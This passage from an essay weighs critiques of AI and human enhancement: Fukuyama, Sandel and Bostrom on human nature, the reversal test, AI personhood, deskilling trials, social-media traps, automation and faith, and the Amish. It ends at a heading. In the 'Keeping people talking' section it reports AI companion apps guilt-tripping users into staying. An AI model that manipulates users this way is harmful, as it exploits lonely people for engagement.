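There is less evidence about religion, and much of it, like the Lifeway survey of churchgoers, concerns churches more than politics. In 2016, Pew surveyed about 4,700 adults on gene editing for babies, brain implants and synthetic blood for healthy people. Most highly religious Americans thought these would be "meddling with nature", while most of the least religious thought they were no different from other ways people try to better themselves. Religion therefore seems to predict opposition to transhumanism better than it predicts views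 on the power of AI companies, an issue on which Bannon can agree with a secular socialist.

### China and prosperity

Optimists reply that the populists would leave American workers poorer and less safe. They argue that AI will bring cures and much faster growth, and that a country needs that wealth before it can share it. They also say that the United States is racing China, and that any hesitation could let China become the dominant power this century. Even Dreher accepts part of this. He told Blum that China has no restrictions in these matters and will dominate America unless America does the same, although he thinks people may lose their humanity as a result.

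The argument from China is a good one against a ban that only the United States would observe, but it is weaker against most of what the sceptics ask for. China has made companies register public chatbots with the state since 2023, largely to control political speech, and it still competes with the United States in AI. An American law to keep children away from AI companions would hardly slow the development of military AI. Some optimists, including David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, want to sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. They say this keeps China dependent on American technology, but many China hawks who otherwise welcome AI think it helps a rival.

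Miller replies that America and China are "racing off a cliff". If both governments believed that superintelligence would destroy them, neither would gain by secretly building it, and they could agree to stop without much trust. His logic is sound, but it depends on what each side believes. A government that saw a 10 percent chance of ruin and a 90 percent chance of ruling the world might keep going, and its rival would then worry about finishing second. So Miller's treaty would need inspections as well as a shared fear of superintelligence.

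## Is there a human nature that technology can damage?

Someone who says that AI damages human nature needs a theory of human nature, because the claim makes sense only if people have a nature and technology can affect it. Populists can object to the power of AI companies without such a theory.

Thinkers on these questions hold three main views of human nature. To see how they differ, suppose doctors could safely edit an embryo so that the child would never feel jealousy.

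Many Christians and classical philosophers believe that all human beings share a fixed nature. First Things' *Our Posthuman Future*, a review of a 2002 book by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, says both groups trace people's greatness and misery to it. On this view, a genetically edited child is as human as anyone else. Her parents may still have dishonoured her by treating her as something to design, and that would be wrong even if she turned out happy.

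Others think human nature is a cluster of capacities that evolution produced. If they are right, the edit has changed human nature slightly, and the species would be different if every couple made the same choice. Whether that would be damage depends partly on facts, such as what else jealousy does for people.

On the third account, culture and tools have always made people what they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) calls human nature "dynamic, partially human-made, and improvable", and suggests that a hunter-gatherer might already regard people who read, drive and file taxes as posthuman. Critics of the edit would then have to show that the child's life was worse, not just that it was new. This account still allows for damage, because habits can get worse, and Boyd's council thinks they can become a second nature.

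### Fukuyama's Factor X

Fukuyama wants to protect equal rights. As the podcast host Joseph Walker explains in *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, he thinks people can have equal rights only if they share some quality that makes them equal. He bases rights on human nature because citizens disagree about religion, and law and custom vary between countries. He calls the shared quality "Factor X", and says it is reason, language, moral choice, emotions and consciousness combined in a whole, rather than any one of them alone. Every human being has the genes to develop it. Genetic engineering could change those genes, and rich families would probably get it first. Fukuyama fears that enhanced people would then claim more rights than everyone else.

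Bostrom replies that societies do not have a fixed amount of moral status to hand out. Western countries extended it to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and could extend it to enhanced people too. This is a good answer to the claim that a caste system would be inevitable. But reformers won those extensions largely by arguing that the excluded people were the same as everyone else in every way that mattered, and that argument would be harder to make if people really did differ in those ways.

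The abilities in Fukuyama's bundle also come in degrees, which is awkward because he wants the bundle to support equality. In a 2025 interview, Walker's *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he compared his dog's emotions to those of a three- or four-year-old child, and thought Neanderthals might deserve protection from suffering but not the vote. He also said that people with severe Alzheimer's disease lose some rights, such as the right to drive. He could answer that the rights to drive and vote depend on competence and the right not to be enslaved doesn't, but he would then need to base that right on something other than the abilities in the bundle.

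A reviewer in The Christian Century agreed with Fukuyama that rights need a coherent account of human nature, but found his too thin and asked what had happened to faith, hope and love.

### Sandel on children as gifts

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, tries to object to enhancement without relying on a fixed human essence. In a 2004 essay, excerpted in Macmillan's *The Case against Perfection*, he argues that the main harm of choosing a child's traits is to the parents' character. People choose their friends and spouses but not their children, so parenthood teaches them what the theologian William May called an "openness to the unbidden". Parents who choose their child's traits miss that lesson, even if the child is free and happy.

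Sandel thinks parents would lose some humility and carry much more responsibility. If a boy struggled with mathematics, the neighbours could ask why his parents hadn't chosen a better embryo. Sandel also expects that successful people would feel less solidarity with everyone else, because they would see their talents as achievements instead of luck. He doesn't object to medicine, which he thinks lets a child's natural capacities flourish.

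Sandel admits that ambitious parents already hire tutors and tennis coaches. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, whom the Macmillan textbook quotes, replies that he is therefore really objecting to a style of parenting, and that giving children some genetic advantages might make their lives better. She is right that a mother could choose an embryo's genes and still love whatever child she got. Sandel's argument is more convincing about a whole society in which everyone expects parents to choose, since a couple who wanted to leave their child's genes to chance would then have to defend their decision.

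### The bad parts of human nature

Bostrom thinks some of what nature gives people is harmful, such as cancer and dementia. He writes that a parent who treated children as nature treats people would be jailed for child abuse and murder. He also thinks human nature itself includes a readiness to cheat, torture and kill.

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan turned this into a more careful argument in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He argues that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, so people can't decide whether to keep a trait just by knowing that it is natural. They need some other standard to sort the good from the bad, and once they have it, they can judge a proposed change by that standard directly, so appealing to human nature adds nothing.

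In reply, Fukuyama accepts that people can't derive rights directly from nature and says that they have to reason about which human ends matter. This concedes much of Buchanan's point, but that reasoning still depends on facts about human nature. Solitary confinement, for example, is cruel because human beings are social, and it might not be cruel to a creature that preferred to live alone.

Fukuyama also replies that good and bad traits depend on each other. In an essay on transhumanism, he argues that people who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. If so, the parents who edited out their daughter's jealousy also took away her ability to love, without meaning to. Buchanan answers that living things are not so tightly connected that every change spoils the rest, and that evolution works like a tinkerer rather than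 a master engineer. Both may be right about different traits. Many people who take common antidepressants report feeling both joy and sorrow less strongly, which supports Fukuyama, though depression itself can have the same effect. Vaccines, by contrast, have made people immune to smallpox with no known harm to their character.

### The reversal test and a better memory

Bostrom suspects that many people oppose enhancement simply because they are used to things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check this. It starts from psychological experiments. In one, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90 percent kept what they had, although on average half should have preferred the other gift.

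Memory is a good case for the test because scientists have already improved it in animals. Sandel's essay *The Case Against Perfection*, available from the Catholic Education Resource Center, describes how mice with extra copies of a memory-related gene learned faster, remembered for longer and passed the improvement on to their offspring.

Suppose a safe, cheap treatment would let everyone remember a fifth more. A critic thinks society would be worse off, because people would hold grudges and grieve for longer. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be better if everyone remembered a fifth less. If she says no, she believes that

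*V*(*m* + *d*) < *V*(*m*) and *V*(*m* − *d*) < *V*(*m*)

where *m* is how much people remember now, *d* is the change, and *V* is how well society does at each level. She thinks, in other words, that human memory is already at a peak, with lower ground on both sides. Since few points on a curve are peaks, she needs to explain why people happen to be standing on one. If she can't, she may just be biased towards the status quo.

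She might say that evolution put people there. But evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make anyone happy, and human memory evolved before writing existed. She might say that any change is risky, but the surprises could also be good ones. An ape-like ancestor deciding whether to become as intelligent as a modern human could not have foreseen poetry. Or she might point to the disruption of changing over, such as schools having to rewrite their exams. Americans still use miles for this kind of reason, even though few doubt that the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord answer that people would go through the disruption once and enjoy the benefits permanently.

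They also have a second version of the test, which takes all these replies into account. In it, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's memory from 100 to 80. Doctors offer a permanent treatment that adds 20 points, keeping it at 100, and nearly everyone agrees to take it. Years later the chemical disappears, and memory rises to 120. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to get back to 100. But if 120 is good in that case, people have a strong reason to take the treatment today, even with no chemical in the water.

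Bostrom and Ord complain that Kass's council came close to applying the reversal test in *Beyond Therapy* and then dropped the subject. The council had doubts about much longer lives and said it would not want shorter ones, yet it denied that the present length was ideal. Bostrom and Ord think Sandel may pass the test, because he seems to want parents to have less control over their children than they have now.

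Conservatives can answer the first version of the test well. The current level of human memory may be the best one because people have arranged their lives around it. Married couples rely on forgetting most of their quarrels, courts refuse to hear very old claims partly because witnesses forget, and a widow can expect her grief to ease. Nobody designed these arrangements, so nobody can list what would stop working if people remembered more. Bostrom and Ord accept a simple version of this reply when they discuss height, since making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and doors and cars fit people as they are. Fukuyama adds that human emotions evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, and that anyone who tries to manage them will probably cause "consequences that no one ever thought of".

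The second version is harder to answer, because a conservative would not poison the water either. But she might hope that the chemical took 50 years to clear, so that couples and courts had time to adjust. An essay in Compact compares a society to a family home, which can gain a new wing or roof over the decades and still be the same home, but not if it burns down overnight and someone puts up a different building. This reply leaves open the possibility that people with better memories might eventually be better off, so it is an argument for going slowly, not for staying at 100. Clarke (2016) thinks Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way for critics of enhancement to meet the burden of proof, and overestimated how many situations their test is useful in.

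People who worry that AI models will weaken memory pass the test easily. They object only to memory getting worse, and would be glad if people remembered more through practice.

### If God gives dignity, what can AI threaten?

Religious critics of AI face a dilemma. If nobody can lose the dignity that God gives, alarm about AI seems unnecessary, but if AI can take that dignity away, some people may already lack it. One answer is the Catholic distinction between a permanent dignity and other kinds of dignity that people can lose.

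Most Christian writers accept that nobody can lose their human dignity, but argue that other people can fail to recognise it or prevent its exercise. Slavery was wrong because a slave had the same worth as his owner. If slavery had removed his dignity, there would have been nothing left to violate. Pope Leo used similar language in an October 2025 address, quoted in RealClearReligion's *AI Is a Tool, Not a Soul* (2025). He warned that AI, if people conceive of it as an alternative to humans, "can gravely violate their infinite dignity", but he did not say that it could reduce or remove that dignity.

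Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Commonweal that it is dehumanising "in the most morally serious way" to deprive people of the capacity to develop and use their conscience. A social worker who had to follow an AI system's decision on whether to take a child from his parents would still have a conscience, but her employer would have made it irrelevant to the most serious decision in her working life. After ten years, she might no longer consult it.

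This resolves the dilemma, but it also makes the religious complaint less distinctive. An atheist can also see that the social worker has lost something and study whether people in her position become less careful. Belief in God explains why the loss is so serious, but it doesn't give the believer a separate way to detect it, because a dignity that never changes cannot show damage.

### What people are worth when machines are better

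Sullivan writes that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many people "lazily believed" that human beings were special because they could solve abstract problems. Now a phone can often do this better and faster. If human worth depended on that ability, it would shrink a little with each new model, or the model would be worth more than its owner. Sullivan denies that what makes software valuable has any bearing on why a human life is valuable.

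People may still feel diminished. The *Compact* essay argues that AI has undermined people's status as "the distinctive bearers of language", and calls this a moral and cosmological cataclysm. This is a claim about people's rank rather than their worth. A translator who has spent 30 years learning Portuguese may believe that God loves her as much as ever and still struggle to explain what was remarkable about her skill. But people once thought that the sun went round the earth, and when they learned otherwise, most adjusted to a less central position without valuing each other less.

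Some writers base moral worth on consciousness instead. On this view, a clever machine that feels nothing would not outrank people, but one that feels might. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that if consciousness is central to moral standing, the interests of future AI systems might outweigh human ones. Fukuyama doubts that a machine's behaviour could ever settle whether it feels anything, and admits he has no idea how anyone would find out.

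Worth that comes with being human does not depend on whether there is a human nature that technology can damage. America Magazine's November 2026 editorial, *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity*, makes this point in religious terms, saying that God's action gives people "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares".

Catholics also give some weight to abilities. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) calls intelligence an essential aspect of how God made people in his image. Sullivan's *Dignity vs. consciousness* (2026) holds that human minds do more than process information, because they grasp truth, goodness and beauty. A newborn grasps none of these yet, so these abilities cannot be the whole basis of her dignity. Catholics usually answer that she has dignity because she belongs to a kind of being whose nature is to grasp them, even if illness means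 she never will.

Critics reply that basing dignity on being human favours the species of the people who thought of it. In Jacobsen's interview *Jeff Sebo on Ethics, Sentience, and the Future of Moral Consideration*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo challenges human exceptionalism, which he defines as the assumption that humans always matter most and should always come first. Slave owners also ranked people by birth in a way that favoured themselves. The comparison is fair against the claim that only humans can have dignity. It is much weaker against the claim that being human is *enough* for dignity, which protects the newborn and the man with dementia and leaves open who else might have it. Christians, for example, already believe in angels, who are persons but not human.

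### Whether the law should treat AI as a person

Legislators have begun to take positions on whether AI can be a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", mainly to settle who would pay for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not adopt the idea. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare that AI systems are not sentient.

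Legal personhood is different from dignity. Companies are legal persons that can own property and face lawsuits, though nobody thinks a company has feelings. A conservative could therefore oppose personhood for AI on practical grounds, without knowing whether the system was conscious. For instance, a firm might blame a penniless AI "person" for harm the firm caused. The Ohio bill goes further than this argument requires by also taking a position on whether AI can feel, which legislators can't settle by vote the way they can settle who may own property.

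Voting would be the hardest right to extend to AIs. *The Stakes of AI Moral Status*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the question of how to allocate votes to copies of an AI. A company could win an election by making enough copies if each had a vote, but copies that shared one vote would not be equal citizens. Fukuyama's fear that new kinds of beings would undermine equal rights is much more plausible for AIs that can be copied than for people with slightly better genes.

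Popular opinion may matter more than philosophy in deciding whether AI systems get rights. Walker suggested to Fukuyama that they could win rights merely by convincing enough people that they were conscious, and Fukuyama thought it possible. Will, Mitch and colleagues report in *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* that Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind want continuing public debate to decide how to treat such systems. Refusing to make AI a legal person would not settle that debate, since a state could still ban cruelty to a machine that could suffer, just as Utah bans cruelty to dogs, which are not legal persons either.

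## Can the gains be had without the losses?

People who disagree about human nature may still want to keep the same things, such as a doctor's skill or a teenager's friendships. They need to know whether keeping them means giving up the wealth AI could create. Ellul thought the good and bad effects of technology always come together, but that claim is too broad to test. Anyone who believes it about AI has to explain why a particular gain comes with a particular loss, and there are four likely explanations.

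The gains from AI may be hard to separate from the losses for several reasons. A law firm that trains its juniors slowly can lose clients to competitors that don't. A student who leaves an app that all her friends use may hardly hear from them again. A pupil who habitually uses AI help can save effort but miss the practice he needed. Some harms also persist because companies profit from them, as when a chatbot's messages pressure a lonely man not to log off. A law that addresses one of these causes may leave the others in place.

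### Falling behind

Competition is hardest to escape in war. Boyd describes AI systems that reportedly helped Israel choose targets much faster in Gaza in 2023, and helped the United States do the same in Iran in 2026. A person still chose to fire each missile, but news reports suggest that operators of the American system had too little time to check the information behind its choices. An army that gave its operators an hour for each target would probably make fewer terrible mistakes, but it would also strike far fewer targets than an enemy that did not wait. Only an agreement between the two sides would relieve the pressure to act quickly, and enemies rarely trust each other enough to make one.

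Most competition is less deadly, and some of it produces nothing. If 100 graduates apply for a job and all of them have AI write their covering letters, the letters improve but there is still only one job. The employer also learns less about the applicants, because work done with AI can be a poorer guide to a person's skill, as Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Society would lose almost nothing if everyone had to write the letter in a supervised room, but people would die if a rule prevented the use of AI to look for new medicines. So when people say that competition forces them to use AI, it matters whether the use does any good beyond putting them ahead of someone else.

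Competition can also reduce the gains themselves. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, while firms hire fewer juniors because AI does the routine work that used to train them. A firm that pays to train a junior can lose her to a rival, so every firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

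Governments have dealt with this problem before. The American government helps hospitals pay to train young doctors, and a levy on accounting firms could pay for trainees in the same way. The levy would be easy to defend as long as the economy needed human experts. If AI became good enough that the economy no longer needed them, the training would not pay for itself, and the levy's supporters would have to argue that the skill is good for the person who has it.

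### Being left out

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested how much American college students' attachment to TikTok and Instagram depends on other students using them. They first asked more than 1,000 students how much money they would need to give up the platform they used for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. They then asked how much students would need if the other participants at their university also got an offer to quit. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to leave together, themselves included.

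The students had a reason to answer honestly. A random draw set the actual offer, so someone who named too high a price could miss a payment she would have been glad to take. According to an earlier version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), the researchers also promised to carry out the collective shutdown if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. On average, students put the chance of this happening at about 45 percent.

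| Average answer from users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other students were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would *pay* for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

Let *U*(*n*) be how well off someone is if she uses an app along with *n* other people, and *N*(*n*) how well off she is if they use it and she doesn't. She is trapped when

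*N*(*n*) < *U*(*n*) < *N*(0)

She would rather use the app than be the only one without it, but she would be happiest if nobody had it. Economists who looked only at the first row of the table would conclude that TikTok was worth $55 a month to the average user. Some of the wealth that new technology seems to create may be overstated in the same way. If so, a society that gave it up would lose less than the estimated value.

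The results are mixed. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's existence when money was at stake, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps users find a month's break with all their friends more attractive than giving up the app for good. College students are also unusually sociable, so the trap may be weaker for older people.

Much of AI does not work like this. A chatbot that helps with a tax return is just as useful if nobody else has one. When the researchers asked about map apps for comparison, only 5 percent of students wanted a world without them. AI companions could be worse than social media, though. If a girl's friends spend their evenings talking to AI companions, she has fewer people to call, and getting a companion herself would not put her back in touch with them the way joining TikTok would.

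People can escape a network trap by leaving together, so a school or a legislature can do what a single family can't. But they may move straight into another trap. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps much more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they quit on their own. A ban is therefore less lonely than quitting alone, but many users would take their habits to Instagram. A rule that covers all such apps, like Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, has a better chance of working. The economists see a particularly strong case for rules against the features that make people afraid of missing out.

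### Losing practice

Experimenters have tested habit more thoroughly than the other ties. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and the rest had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice grades by 48 percent, and the guarded version raised them by 127 percent. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the guarded version did about as well as the group without AI.

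The trial is good evidence that design can remove most of the harm. It is less encouraging about the gain, because pupils using the guarded version did more than twice as well in practice as pupils working from their notes and textbooks, but learned no more. The hints may not explain all of the difference between the two versions, because the researchers also gave the guarded one the correct solutions, whereas the ordinary one often got the problems wrong.

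Programmers lost skill in a similar way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), who work with Anthropic, had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. This suggests that people can use AI without losing the skill, but doesn't prove it, because the engineers chose how to use the assistant and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

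A larger trial resembles the case of the law firm whose trainees stop writing first drafts. David Autor and colleagues gave some patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months and then tested them without it. The trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, according to the newsletter The Signal. Those who had used the tool beat the others by 0.32 standard deviations on average, enough to lift an average lawyer above about 63 percent of the comparison group. But the average gain came from the senior lawyers. Junior lawyers' scores were more often either good or poor, and Yao reports that the researchers think AI sped up learning for some of them and replaced it for others. So the loss that conservatives predict did not appear on average, but some junior lawyers may have suffered it.

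The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can point them out on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

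A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial can't rule out a small loss, but its margin of error allows at most a 24 percent drop in the odds that an experienced doctor finds a polyp, compared with the Polish estimate of 31 percent for adenomas. A Japanese study of more than 4,700 examinations over three years also found no loss, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, though some of the AI system's developers were on the research team.

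Perhaps these doctors kept their skill because they never stopped using it. The AI pointed to a spot on the screen, but they still had to steer the camera, look, and decide. The pupils in Turkey, by contrast, could skip the whole problem. Yao describes similar evidence from two large trials in Chinese classrooms, where smartphones lowered pupils' performance when pupils used the phones freely and raised it when a teacher guided their use.

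Tests without AI could give people a reason to keep practising. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs of AI use such as solving problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users of a practice website who showed stronger signs tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who were also on the rosters of contests that ban AI. Yao argues that the contests' qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to avoid practising, leaving those who use it to practise. If so, the contests select people who already have good habits and may not lead anyone else to adopt them. Some pupils would likewise still put off revising if their school announced an AI-free exam.

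These remedies also depend on people choosing the harder tool. A pupil whose phone has one chatbot that gives hints and another that gives answers will often choose the one that gives answers. Better AI may make this worse. Boyd quotes Ethan Mollick's worry that users of newer systems are becoming "supplicants who receive the output", because they type a vague request and take no part in the work that follows. Most of the trials tested older systems, which left more of the work to the user.

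Nobody knows yet how these effects add up across a whole population. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that AI companies can see which tasks people give their systems, but not whether those people could still do the tasks alone. Controlled trials measure this better, but only for small groups over short periods.

### Keeping people talking

Companies that earn more when people stay longer have a reason to make leaving hard. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular AI companion apps responded when users said goodbye. Five often tried to keep users there, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. In experiments, such replies led people to chat up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The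 sixth app, designed for mental well-being, used none of these tactics.

Of the four ties, this is the easiest to break. The sixth app shows that the technology does not require the harm. A law against guilt-tripping users would cost the other five apps some revenue, but it would hardly affect economic growth, and few users would miss the practice.

Gains and losses that have been separated are also easy to tie together again in a new way. Firms can profit by making life worse for people who don't buy their products, as Bursztyn and colleagues argued in 2023. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from other brands of phone in green bubbles. Some teenagers find the green embarrassing, and a few of them will want an iPhone to avoid it. If a legislator banned green bubbles, Apple could look for another way to make people feel worse for not owning an iPhone.

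Removing manipulation might not be enough to protect lonely people. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). No version was clearly safe. Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were linked to slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence.

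People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable. But they chose how much time to spend, and lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The trial gives little support to the idea that a better voice or a safer topic would solve the problem.

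### Automation and faith

AI may weaken religious faith even if nobody designs it to do so. In *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (2023), the psychologist Joshua Jackson and colleagues used data on more than three million people. They found that religion declined faster in countries and American cities with more robots and AI, and that people whose work exposed them to these technologies tended to be less religious. The pattern held when the researchers allowed for wealth, access to electricity and telecommunications, and other common explanations. In an experiment, people who read about advances in AI expressed less religious conviction than people who read about other advances in science.

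The researchers think people have always turned to gods for help with things beyond human power, and that automation now provides some of that help. A farmer who can see next week's weather on his phone has less reason to pray for rain. If this is right, faith fades because the technology works. Habit and profit have little to do with it, and neither a law nor a better design would help.

Most of the evidence is correlational, however, and experiments on what people say a few minutes after reading an article can't show what they will believe in ten years. The robots in the data mostly welded cars and moved boxes. Chatbots might weaken religion more, because they offer advice about grief and guilt that people used to seek from a priest. So far there is little sign of this in the United States. The Pew Research Center found that the Christian share of the population had been falling for years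 but stayed fairly steady between 2019 and 2024, when chatbots arrived.

How much the finding should worry believers depends on what they think faith is for. Someone who prayed only for rain was already treating religion as a technique, as Soloveitchik feared people would, and may have lost less than the survey figures suggest. A pastor might reply that many people first come to church because they want something and stay for other reasons.

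### When a way of life stops making sense

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) considers what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, in which human abilities collapse as AI takes over mental work. He thinks the closest parallel is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

He describes several feedback loops that could produce such a collapse. A student who reads that AI now beats 85 percent of competitive programmers may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, the same AI will beat 95 percent of the next generation without having improved. People who stop doing mathematics may also get worse at the abstract thinking they need elsewhere. Students learn less from classmates who have stopped trying, and children who grow up among adults without work have fewer examples of diligence and patience to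 copy.

Chess is a reason to doubt that the first loop always runs. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet people still study the game for years, and Yao cites evidence that training against computers made players better. But chess players compete only with each other, and they enjoy the game, whereas fewer people would learn bookkeeping for enjoyment.

The philosopher Jonathan Lear described the deeper loss in *Radical Hope* (2006), a study of the Crow people of the American plains. A Crow warrior won honour by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it. After the Crow moved to a reservation and the United States stopped wars between tribes, a man could still plant a stick in the ground, but the act no longer meant anything. Their chief, Plenty Coups, said of the time after the buffalo disappeared, "After this nothing happened."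 Lear takes him to mean that the Crow had lost the ideas by which they could tell whether a life was going well.

A bookkeeper who loses her job loses less than the Crow did, because she and her former colleagues still know what good bookkeeping is. If machines kept all the world's books for 50 years, her granddaughter might not understand why bookkeepers had been proud of their work. The parallel with the Crow becomes strong only if this happens to most occupations within a few years, so that people have nothing else to be good at.

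It is weaker as an account of causes. Carvalho himself notes that colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their parents, and attacked religious ceremonies and political institutions. New technology alone had not done this to the Crow. They got horses in the eighteenth century, changed almost everything about how they lived, and flourished. They had chosen to ride, but other people decided that they would live on a reservation.

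Some evidence indicates that having a choice matters even after a disaster. In 1998 psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared youth suicide rates in nearly 200 indigenous communities in British Columbia. Many had no youth suicides over five years, while others had rates far above the national average. The communities with the most control over their own affairs, including their schools, health services and land claims, had the fewest suicides. Healthier communities may have been better at winning control, so the comparison does not prove that control saved lives. But it suggests that how fast AI spreads may matter less than whether the people affected have any say in it.

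### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian people of about 400,000 who live mostly in the rural United States, have made such choices for more than a century. They ask how a device will affect their families and their church, and they often accept it in an altered form.

The decision belongs to the church district, a group of perhaps 30 families who worship in one another's homes. Usually a member starts using something new, and the neighbours watch what happens. If it seems to cause trouble, the ministers talk to him. Twice a year, before communion, the members meet to go over the *Ordnung*, the mostly unwritten rules they live by. The ministers ask every baptised man and woman to agree to it, and a serious dispute can delay communion. Districts reach different answers, so a farmer may be allowed to use a machine that is forbidden to his cousin in the next county, and he can lose it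 if his district later decides against it.

Telephones show how the method works. Amish leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned them from homes around 1910, but later allowed several families to share one in a small shed outside. People can call the doctor from the shed, but the phone doesn't interrupt dinner, and they are unlikely to chat there for long in winter. The Amish also ride in other people's cars but don't own them, because families with cars would move farther apart. If they treated AI the same way, they might put one shared terminal in a shed, where people could ask about a sick cow but would find it inconvenient to seek company late at night.

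The Amish have also had to deal with competition. In the 1960s, dairies told farmers in Lancaster County to cool their milk in tanks that normally ran on mains electricity, which the Amish did not use. A farmer who refused would have had nobody to sell to. According to the sociologist Donald Kraybill, who studied the Amish for decades, the bishops agreed to tanks that ran on diesel engines but would not let the dairies collect milk on Sundays. Farmers could keep selling their milk and still observe the Sabbath, though the new arrangement brought some noise and expense.

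The Amish face less pressure to join networks such as group chats, because their neighbours haven't joined either. Their way of life is not dying out, since most Amish children choose baptism as adults and the population doubles about every 20 years.

Amish communities require a lot of their members in return. Children leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1972. A girl who wants to become a surgeon has to leave her community and make up several years of school. If a baptised member leaves, her parents may no longer eat at the same table with her. Most conservatives who admire the Amish would not give a bishop that much power over their own families, and a district's rules might not last long without that power.

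The Amish also rely on people who live differently. They go to modern hospitals, hire drivers, sell furniture to tourists, and buy engines and solar panels that others invented. Amish families in Lancaster County take children with rare inherited diseases to a clinic that uses genetic testing, which a society whose schooling ended at eighth grade could not have developed. The Amish have separated many of technology's benefits from its harms, but partly by leaving the research to others, so a whole country that lived as they do would have to get its medicines from other countries.

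## Do people need work to live well?

The Amish limit their machines partly so that everyone still has work to do. Popes and populists think paid work forms character and earns respect, so they expect that people would suffer in a country that did the opposite and let AI do nearly all its work, even if the state paid them well. Many optimists think an income and free time would be enough for people to live well.

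They disagree partly about what counts as work. John Paul II used the word for almost any purposeful human activity, so caring for children at home counts. Leo XIV mostly discusses employment. A critic of *Magnifica Humanitas* at the website Catholic Stand complains that Leo relies on the categories of 1891 and 1981. The popes of those years were mainly defending workers whom employers needed.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023) describes the social psychologist Marie Jahoda's theory that, besides income, a job gives people a timetable, regular activity, company outside the family, a share in a common purpose and a recognised place in society. A government can replace lost wages by bank transfer, but it can't replace the other benefits that way. Researchers can test the theory. If Jahoda was right, people who lose a job should do worse even if they keep their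 income, and a job should help people more than the same amount of money would. People who get a timetable, company and respect from somewhere else should manage well without a job.

### A village without work

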